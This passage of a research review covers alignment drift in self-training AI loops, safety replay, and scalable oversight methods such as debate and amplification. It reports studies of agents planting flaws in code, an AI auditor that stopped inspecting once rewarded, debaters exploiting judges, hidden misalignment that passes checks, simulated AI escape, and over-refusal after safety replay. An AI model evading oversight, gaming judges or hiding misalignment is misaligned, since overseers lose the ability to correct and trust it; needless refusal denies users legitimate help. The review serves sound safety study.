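The second step is also sound, but it shows only that information cannot increase. Information could still stay the same, as it does when a computer file is copied a thousand times without error. The claim that it declines depends on the fourth step, which is an assumption. Neural networks generalise, so training on a sample of outputs can raise or lower the probability of outputs outside that sample. The paper's formal conclusion is therefore that isolated systems "typically" degrade once their outputs have become concentrated. Its title and abstract go further than the proof by calling the loss constant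 and inevitable.

A simple defence, even in isolation, would be to store a fixed set of safety examples before the loop is closed and train the agents on them in every round. This would preserve the existing information about human standards, though it would add none. One of the remedies that Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, is similar in that it compares the agents with the original model at intervals and rolls them back if they have moved too far.

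A fixed store of corrective data cannot cover dangers that nobody had thought of when it was made. An isolated system cannot learn anything new about what people want, which matters more as the system moves into unfamiliar situations.

The fifth step also uses "safety" in an unusual sense. An agent that answered every dangerous request with the same polite refusal would move away from the ideal distribution without harming anyone.

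Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems, both built on Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. Over the rounds, the average harmfulness of its replies under an automated attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and its scores on a test of common misconceptions fell. The other system, in which agents stored summaries of their conversations, lost resistance to attack more slowly but became less truthful faster. The study did not include a comparison system with outside correction. The paper's examples from Moltbook, such as agents elaborating an invented religion called Crustafarianism, are selected conversations and do not show how common such behaviour is.

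An automatic alarm could at least alert people to a problem. *SAHOO* uses a drift index that combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of a model's outputs. The loop stops when the index exceeds 0.44, a threshold set from 18 trial tasks. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subjects tested, but the truthfulness tasks produced 170 rule violations, more than half of them fabrications. A low average on such an index is therefore weak evidence that a model's outputs follow the rules. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

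### Model collapse and human data

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can damage it even if no reward pushes it in a bad direction. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe model collapse as the decline of generative models when each generation trains on more and more output from earlier ones. Common patterns become too common, rare ones disappear, and the outputs become more alike.

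Chance alone can make a model lose rare answers when it is retrained on its own output. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a rare disease, and the next model learns from 100 of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease. If the new model copies the frequencies it has seen, it will never mention the disease, and neither will later models trained only on its output. With no human data, such a loop eventually produces only one answer. An answer that starts with a 30% share has a 30% chance of being that one.

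Human data can bring lost patterns back. In a simple model that Xie and Hu give, each round's training data is a mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × model output

Here λ is the share written by the model. Suppose the model copies the mixture exactly, but some bias in how developers select its outputs shifts each new batch by d. The drift then follows

e(n+1) = λ(e(n) + d)

and settles at λd/(1 − λ). With half human data it settles at d, with a tenth at 9d, and with none it grows without limit. The human share, 1 − λ, plays the part of the correction strength in Model A. Unlike the corrections in Model A, it does not suffer from delay as long as what people want stays the same.

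Developers can let the human share of the training data shrink if they keep the original data. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the latest model's output, while under accumulation it trains on the human data and every batch of output since. To compare the two, suppose each model estimates an average from its training data and then generates a new batch of the same size, scattered around that estimate. The table gives the typical random error as a multiple of the first model's.

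| Retraining rounds | Replace the data | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

The error grows as the square root of the number of generations when each model's output replaces the earlier training data. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds 1.3 times its original value, even though human data makes up 1% of the total after 100 rounds. Each new batch has less influence than the one before, so later errors have little effect.

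Accumulation is less effective against a steady bias. If every batch shifts by d in the same direction, the total shift after 100 rounds is 100d with replacement and about 4.2d with accumulation. The shift under accumulation keeps growing, though very slowly.

Published results disagree on how much synthetic data is safe. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that accumulating data keeps errors bounded and that mixing in real data stabilises training, but also that even a small share of synthetic data can do harm. They point out that researchers have no agreed definition of collapse, which makes such results hard to compare. For example, a model that ends up slightly worse than one trained only on human data has collapsed under a strict definition but not under a loose one.

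Xie and Hu write that researchers generally regard collapse as irreversible. This is true when a model is trained only on its own output. A developer who has kept the human data or an early version of the model can restart training from either.

### What a verifier adds

Before training on model output, developers usually have a person or another model reject the worst of it. Yi and colleagues studied how this filtering affects training over many rounds. In their mathematical model, a learner estimates an unknown quantity from a little real data and generates new data from its estimate. A verifier with its own imperfect estimate of the quantity accepts only the items close enough to that estimate, and the learner retrains on them.

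In a hypothetical example, the true average temperature of a room is 21 degrees, a learner's first estimate is 22, and the verifier believes the answer is 20. In each round, the learner generates many readings scattered around its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The verifier accepts those between 18 and 22, and their average becomes the new estimate.

| Round | Learner's estimate | Distance from the truth |
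|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 21.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.9 |

At first the verifier rejects half of the readings, almost all of them too high, so the estimate falls quickly towards the truth. It then falls past the truth, because the verifier rejects more high readings than low ones until the estimate reaches the verifier's own belief of 20. After ten rounds the estimate is nearly as far from the truth as it was at the start.

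Yi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their setting. Filtering reduces random error early on but introduces the verifier's bias, and in the long run the learner converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the end point. The verifier corresponds to the biased judge in Model A.

The early gains can be large. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. By the end, it drew sharp digits that looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 pictures in the collection. Without the filter, the same procedure severely degraded the images. The improvement came from knowledge that the verifier supplied and the first 500 pictures lacked.

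A verifier is therefore most useful while it has information the model lacks. Once the model has learned that information, further rounds with the same verifier gain little and may do harm, so developers need to find a better verifier or stop. The verifier also has to test the behaviour that retraining could damage. For example, better tests of whether code runs would not have preserved the safety of the Absolute-Zero models.

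### Replaying safety examples during new training

The outside correction that takes the least work is replay, which mixes a few old examples into each round of new training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how well replay protects safety. They trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in succession, with 5,000 examples per task: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. The data came from existing collections rather than the models' own output, so the study tests repeated training in general.

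Without replay, safety fell in all six possible orders of the tasks. On average, the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's share rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on three batches of code alone also reduced safety, so the variety of tasks was not the cause.

For replay, the researchers added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 in every task. The added examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. Supervised replay trains the model to give the written answers in these examples. Matching uses the same examples but trains the model to give every possible next word the same score that the original model gave it. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Wrongly refused" is the share of harmless but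 dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: wrongly refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
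| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, supervised replay cut harmful compliance to 51.1 points below the original model's level but raised wrongful refusals by 53.4 points. Matching changed the two figures by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively.

The difference arises partly because supervised replay corrects more strongly than matching. Training on the tasks alone had raised Mistral's harmful compliance 17.5 points above the original model's. Matching then lowered it by 22.9 points, about 1.3 times the drift, and supervised replay lowered it by 68.6 points, nearly four times the drift. The original Mistral answered half of all harmful requests, so a developer would want compliance well below that level, though a correction of four times the drift would be far too strong if the aim were only to restore the original model. After supervised replay, the model also refuses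 two thirds of the harmless requests in the test.

The two methods also have different targets. Matching preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults, much as a rollback does. It left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama refusing three quarters of the harmless ones. Supervised replay can improve on the original, but because 350 of its 500 examples are refusals, it pushes the model towards refusing in general, so in the terms of Matsunaga's theorem the correction points partly in the wrong direction.

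Developers can adjust the direction by changing the examples. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's wrongful refusals fell by 11 to 15 points under the combined method, while its harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points. The researchers tested this on only two task orders.

These results count against the claim that isolated training necessarily makes models less safe. The 500 examples were fixed before the first task, and nobody judged the models' outputs during training, but the combined method still kept harmful compliance below the original level on the main test for both models in all six task orders. On another set of harmful requests, Llama's compliance rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.7%. The sequence had only three tasks, and a longer one might expose gaps in the examples.

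Ordinary performance tests would not have made the decline in safety or the drawbacks of correcting it obvious. Mistral's final coding scores, for example, ranged only from 53.2 to 54.1 across the four kinds of training. Measuring how much the model had changed internally would also have been misleading. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared this direction before and after training, with 1 meaning no change. Mistral's similarity was almost the same after training on tasks alone (0.74) and after supervised replay (0.72), but it answered 69.6% of harmful requests after the first and 1.0% after the second.

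### Why safety training wears off and returns faster

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of this instability. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and derive how a small training step changes it. The change depends on two forces. The driving force comes from the training examples and pulls the model towards the kind of answer they contain. The rebound force comes from the model's current habits and resists whatever state the model is in. In the simplest case, for a single choice of word,

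change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × [D − S·C₊ + (1 − S)·C₋]

D, the driving force, is how much more the training examples resemble the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. C₊ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random are identical, which measures how concentrated those answers are. C₋ is the same measure for misaligned answers.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time (S = 0.9) and then trains on something unrelated to safety, so D = 0. If its refusals are nearly all alike (C₊ = 0.5, C₋ = 0.1), the bracket is −0.44 and alignment falls. If its refusals are as varied as its other answers (C₊ = 0.1), the bracket is −0.08 and alignment falls less than a fifth as fast. With the more varied refusals and S = 0.1, the bracket is +0.08 and alignment rises, so the force also resists misalignment.

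Researchers gave models safety training from four datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets reached lower safety scores. When compared at equal scores, they also lost safety faster during later training, whether that training was harmful or used a general set of instructions. This is a reason to vary the refusals in a replay set.

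The same account predicts that a model should relearn alignment faster than it first learned it. Before any safety training, a model's few safe replies might be vague changes of subject, which have little in common with the refusals in a training set. Safety training makes its safe replies resemble those refusals. Later training may make safe replies rare again, but the few that remain still resemble the refusals, so D is larger when the training examples return than it was the first time.

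To check this, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it, and then repeated the original training. They began the last stage with versions that scored close to the model before any of this training, so a head start could not explain faster progress. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This was true of refusing harmful requests, writing positive or negative film reviews, and broad misalignment.

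Misaligned models that had been repaired by training on harmless data relapsed after only a few steps of bad training. A repaired model can therefore do as well on a safety test as one that was never misaligned and still be much easier to corrupt. In Model B, this would mean a higher growth factor and a shorter safe gap between corrections, so it may be a mistake to reduce oversight after a successful repair.

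The theory relies on an assumption about how training on one example affects others. Earlier work supports this assumption only for supervised fine-tuning with limited data. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly, and they leave reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work. It is also unclear whether the theory holds at the scale of commercial training.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of misaligning and realigning a model did not return it to its starting point. This is compatible with the faster realignment that Huang and colleagues found, because they measured how quickly a score recovered, and a model can regain most of a score quickly while other changes remain.

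In the Absolute-Zero experiment, self-training lowered the model's safety by 4.5 points and the repair restored 3.25. Whether regular repairs would be enough depends on what happens to the remaining 1.25 points. If every later cycle did the same damage and each repair removed 72% of all the drift so far, the loss remaining after each repair would level off at about 1.7 points. If each repair instead reached only the latest damage, every cycle would add 1.25 points of lasting loss, for a total of 12.5 points after ten cycles. Shao and colleagues repaired their model only once, so their experiment doesn't show which would happen. Developers could find out by running several cycles and comparing each repaired model with the original.

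## Scalable oversight: keeping scarce human judgement accurate

A fixed set of safety examples protects a model only from dangers that people foresaw when they wrote the examples. A long-running loop also needs new human judgements, but people can supply only a limited number. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that keep human judgement useful as a training signal when it is scarce or when the model's work is hard to judge.

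*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed scalable oversight as a problem of frequency. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training episode. The robot therefore learns from quick signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. In the paper's formal version, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them.

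The simplest response is to train only on the labelled episodes, but this makes learning very slow. A better one is to learn which quick signals predict the true reward, and when they do. As a first test, the paper suggested checking whether a program that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it.

Later definitions differ in whether they emphasise scarcity or difficulty. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines scalable oversight as supervising models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define it as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than people. The remedies for the two problems can conflict. People can deal with scarcity by judging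 fewer, well-chosen cases, but if their judgements are often wrong, they need help with each one, which usually takes longer.

### Stretching a weekly budget of labels

Suppose people can judge 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a week while the model produces more and more, and that one kind of fault occurs 20 times a week.

| Outputs a week | Share that people judge | Chance of seeing the fault that week |
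|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If the model trains on every output, the oversight interval grows from 10 outputs to 1,000. Common faults are less of a problem because a fault in 1% of outputs will appear in about ten of the 1,000 labels at any scale, so the same budget measures it equally well.

**Choosing the cases.** A program can score how suspicious each output looks, and people then judge the most suspicious ones. Suppose a million outputs contain 1,000 with a serious fault. The program marks 50,000 outputs as suspicious, including 800 of the faulty ones, but cannot detect the other 200. The table shows how many faults people would find in an average week.

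| Use of the 1,000 labels | Faults the program recognises | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All on random outputs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Half on suspicious outputs, half on the rest | 8 | 0.1 |
| All on suspicious outputs | 16 | 0 |

Using every label on outputs the program flags as suspicious finds 16 times as many faults as random checking, but people would never learn about the kind of fault the program misses. If half the labels went to the other outputs, people would see a fault of that kind about every ten weeks. That wait is part of the fault's oversight latency, and a developer who tracked only the total number of faults found would not notice it.

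People sometimes arrive at this approach by themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test and found that they couldn't finish. They then proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks, or where an error mattered most, such as a failing mark.

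**Helping people judge.** A model can write a critique of an output, listing possible faults for a person to check. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. People can also split a task into smaller questions they can judge, which is the basis of iterated amplification.

**Delegating and auditing.** A model can judge every output while people check a sample of its verdicts. Reward models already judge outputs in place of people. Suppose a model judge passes 950,000 outputs and rejects 50,000 each week, and people recheck a sample of 500 from each group. They find that 10 of the passed outputs are bad and 100 of the rejected ones are good. At those rates, the judge passes about 19,000 bad outputs a week and rejects about 10,000 good ones. It is right about 97% of the time,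 but training on its verdicts would still reward the bad outputs it passes.

The audit has to continue because a judge that was accurate on last month's outputs may not be accurate on today's. A judge that is itself in training may also change, like the auditor that stopped inspecting code once its rewards made it safe to decline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels. At the first, people judge each case. The second uses reusable judges built on human criteria, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth the system generates tasks. At the fifth, the model, its rewards and its tasks develop together. Yang and colleagues warn that the parts of such a loop may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. Human audits are one source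 of those standards.

### Whether debate and critique improve verdicts

Carro and colleagues tested debate on topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The study involved 507 people across five experiments.

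The final 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The low starting point is partly a result of the design, because about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 among 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with debate.

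In both studies the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. A commercial model is usually right, so it is much harder to do better than simply trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this using GPT-4 and told participants that it was usually but not always correct. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and some participants read arguments for both answers before talking to it. This gave no overall advantage, although it helped when the model was wrong. In another, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from the model. Both those with guidance and those without became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

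Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people knowing things the model had not learned, and that part shrinks as models learn more.

There is less evidence for critique. In a controlled study, people found more faulty examples with *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for checking AI-written explanations, than with a simpler tool. A critique can also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. When reviewers have all read the same critique, closer agreement doesn't show that their ratings are more accurate.

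Better verdicts also take more time. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so 1,000 sessions would take 183 hours. If people's mistakes are independent, one verdict with 70.1% accuracy is worth about two and a half verdicts with 63.2% accuracy. If an unaided verdict took two minutes (an invented figure), people could make five or six in the time one debate takes, which would be a better use of their time.

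Extra votes help only if the average voter does better than a coin toss, which may not be true when people share the same mistake. The participants who began at 41.3% accuracy did worse than that, so adding more people like them would tend to make the majority wrong more often. After debate, extra votes can help. When Carro and colleagues combined verdicts in small groups, weighting each by its confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the groups also discuss the question did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

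A developer can also train only on verdicts that people are sure of. After a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the verdicts met that threshold. This filter leaves gaps in the training data where cases are hardest, so it suits routine training better than a search for new faults.

Debate was less dependable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B and from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though Claude's drop could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues had more success by giving AI judges the profiles and beliefs of particular people, which brought the judges' accuracy to 78.5%.

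All these experiments measured single verdicts, but in a training loop the debaters also adapt to the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' review of other work from 2026, one study found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on AI feedback. In another, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Iterated amplification

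Some judgements come too late to train on. For example, a city may need ten years to find out whether a new transit system works well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this example to motivate iterated amplification. A person asks copies of the current model about parts of the question, such as costs, likely use and reliability, then combines their answers into a judgement without waiting for the outcome. The next version of the model learns from that judgement.

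The method runs four processes at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, puts easier subquestions to copies of the current model, and combines the answers.
2. Another model, the human predictor, learns to imitate the person's choices of subquestion and final answer.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and, with copies of the current model, answers many more questions.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

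At first the model answers at random, so the person can handle only questions that need no help from it. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to handle slightly harder ones. In this way, the person's ability to judge is meant to improve as the model does.

One experiment used repeated rearrangements of 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 12 rearrangements, the overseer asks where it is after six, then asks where an item starting there would be after another six. The model eventually learned to answer for up to 64 rearrangements. Across five tasks of this kind, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training and, at worst, somewhat more training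 steps.

The overseer in these experiments was a short program, so the experiments show that the loop can be stable, but not that people can split up messy real questions well enough.

For the loop to keep working, several conditions must hold in every round:

- A person with several copies of the model must do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small.
- The model must learn most of what the person and the copies can do together.
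- The human predictor must stay up to date, because the person responds to answers from a model that keeps changing.
- The training questions must include the subquestions that people will ask, as well as the questions of real interest.

Errors can compound because each answer relies on several others. Suppose the model gets 99% of the simplest questions right, and each question at a harder level needs two correct answers from the level below. Accuracy falls to 92% after three more levels and 72% after five. In the experiments, the assisted overseer was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level down, and the model was less accurate than the overseer it imitated. The losses stayed small because the model came close to mastering each level.

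An overseer can also catch errors before passing them on. In a task to find the shortest path through a network, the program compared two suggestions for the next step and returned a question mark when the answers were inconsistent. If three copies each make independent mistakes 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and comparing them cannot reveal a mistake they all make. A person's consistent bias would also enter every round, because the predictor learns to imitate it.

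Christiano and colleagues found one case where a little delay was useful. The overseer got help from an average of the model's recent versions, covering 1,000 batches of training, instead of from the latest version. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much.

A model can match the overseer's answers without having learned to reach them in an acceptable way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that addresses this with a separate inspection. Whenever the model being imitated changes, a person assisted by the current model examines the model in training. The interval between inspections therefore depends on when the imitated model changes, not on a fixed schedule.

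### When the model outgrows its overseer

Christiano and colleagues' loop relies on each overseer being able to supervise a slightly stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely this is to succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning:

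chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured how ratings in each game rose with a model's general strength, using its Chatbot Arena score as the measure of strength. A lead of 400 points in general strength can translate into a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

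For a model 400 points stronger than its first overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. A debate judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, so the debate figure is less than two percentage points above chance.

These estimates allow for a chain of oversight, in which each successfully overseen model helps to oversee the next. Oversight must succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that both ratings in the game rise one point for every point of general strength.

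| Overseer's lead over an equally capable opponent | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Shortening the steps in a chain of oversight makes each step less likely to fail but adds more steps that can fail. Shorter steps help only when the task already favours the overseer, and even then two steps can be better than four. More frequent handovers therefore cannot fix a method that is unreliable when the overseer and the system it oversees are equally capable.

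Engels and colleagues also propose a "control half life", the time until the chance of still having control falls to half. If handovers come at intervals of τ and each has a probability p of permanent failure, the half life is τ × log(½)/log(1 − p). With p at 10%, this is 3.3 years if handovers come every six months and 1.1 years if they come every two months. Slowing down lengthens the half life even if each handover remains as risky as before.

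These estimates depend on strong simplifications. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and assumed that failures at different steps are independent. Their opponents were models told to play that role, and training might produce more capable ones. They also assumed that the two debaters would really argue against each other. No humans served as overseers, and Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of general strength. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how any real system would perform.

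### A guarantee that survives delay

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that late feedback need not stop an overseer from reaching a safety target. In their system, an agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. A group of weaker models also scores the actions, and each action receives a penalty for differing from a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest value of

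usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious it is. After learning how much harm an action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system adjusts its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the target for average harm and η is the size of the adjustment. Caution rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a safe one. If news of each action's harm arrives at most D actions late, then after n actions

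average harm ≤ α + (G + D + 1)/n

where G is the initial shortfall in caution, measured in steps of size η. The table shows this limit for a target of 5% and G = 10.

| Actions so far | No delay | Delay of up to 100 actions | Delay of up to 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 16.1% | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

Delay adds only a temporary error to the average. But in Model A, corrections that are too strong and too late make drift swing more and more widely, and in Model B, drift can outgrow late corrections. The results differ because of Overman and Bayati's assumptions.

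Their system always has a harmless fallback action, and enough caution always makes it choose that action. Past harm cannot make this correction less effective, whereas drift in Model B grows from one round to the next. Harm is also capped at 1, which limits how far a single report can move λ. In Model A, by contrast, larger drift triggers a larger correction, so swings can build. The guarantee covers only average harm, so caution may still swing between too much and too little as long as the harm evens out.

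The delay term allows up to about D units of extra harm. Later good behaviour lowers the average but does not undo that harm. If news of harm takes a week to arrive, D is 1,000 for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week and a million for one that takes a million. In both cases, the limit needs about 100 weeks to come within one percentage point of the target, so a "temporary" effect can last about two years.

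Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 software repairs, with feedback after every choice. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent produced three repairs for each problem, and in about half the cases it had instructions to plant a flaw in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each repair ten times. With a 5% target, 5.0% of the chosen repairs contained a planted flaw, compared with 55.0% when the system always chose the most thorough repair. The system solved 14.3% of the problems, fewer than the 29.0% it solved without oversight but more than the 12.0% it solved when it always used the fallback.

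The proof also requires that every harm is eventually discovered. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that accurate labels are often sparse in practice, and that a method for controlling long-run averages suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes.

### Overseers who tire

One objection to frequent oversight is that it wears out the people who provide it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could make human approval a poor training signal. An AI agent asks its user to approve so many steps that the user stops reading the requests closely. If developers count approvals as successes, training rewards work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Users then have even less reason to look carefully, and their approvals become even less informative.

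In Model B, frequent checks by a tired overseer can do worse than rare checks by an alert one. If drift grows by 10% a round, an alert overseer who removes half of it every seven rounds keeps it under control. A tired overseer who checks every round but removes only 8% each time still lets drift grow by about 1% a round.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to their own objection by proposing changes to how people work. Developers can request approval only for decisions that need human judgement, and group related actions into a single review. People can record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, which makes them less likely to adopt it automatically. Breaks and rotation limit fatigue, and a second reviewer can audit past approvals.

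Organisations can also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors one month and 11 of 20 the next, the organisation has evidence that the reviewer's attention is declining, even if the approval rate hasn't changed. A developer could use the same figures to give approvals from inattentive periods less weight in training.

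These measures have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and people may prefer systems that demand less thought. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for fatigue, lost skills and users' preference for agreeable answers, but they present the full training loop as a possibility and did not measure it. Sceptics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a long plan that is much harder to follow.

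### Drift that the checks miss

Even alert overseers can correct only the drift they detect. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) examines the possibility that repeated correction gradually leaves only the drift that nobody can see. If developers repair or replace every model that fails a check, any misaligned models that remain will be ones that passed.

Suppose 5% of the well-behaved agents in a large group drift in each round. Checks catch four out of five of these, and developers replace them with well-behaved agents. The other 1% drift undetected. After 50 rounds, nearly 40% of the group has undetected drift. The checks now catch only 2.4% of the group each round, down from 4%, which would look like progress to the developers. The rate fell because fewer well-behaved agents are left to drift.

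Clymer and colleagues also give reasons why the process may be slow or may not happen. Replacement favours stable agents, since those that drift quickly are caught sooner. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, this slowed the decline over time, and the share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When few agents were stable at the start, a lot of hidden drift built up before the decline slowed.

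Hidden misalignment is also a very specific state for a model to reach by accident, because the model would have to acquire the wrong aims and still pass every test. Random changes might just as easily push it back out. If hiding the problem made the model worse at its work, ordinary training would discourage the hiding.

Better checks also help, especially those that find faults the routine checks miss. In the example above, if an independent audit every ten rounds exposed half of the hidden drift, the hidden share would settle between about 9% and 17% instead of rising indefinitely. This works only if the audit keeps finding half. Repeated selection against the same audit could gradually make it less effective, so developers need to keep improving their audits.

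There is little direct evidence on whether repeated correction selects for hidden drift. Clymer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged good behaviour, then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to protect itself. Its behaviour barely changed. In a similar test, GPT-4o mini's misalignment rose and then fell, for reasons they could not explain. Neither test included repeated corrections, so the results don't settle the question. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice, though they think it could fit more capable systems better than current ones.

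## AI systems that do the research, and human review that arrives later

In the loops described so far, people mostly chose the training data, wrote the rewards and decided when to start another round. At the leading AI companies in late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of this work. They write code, propose experiments and analyse the results, which shape the next generation of models. People see a smaller share of the decisions and may review some only after the company has built a newer model on them.

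In July 2026, 1,386 staff at these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

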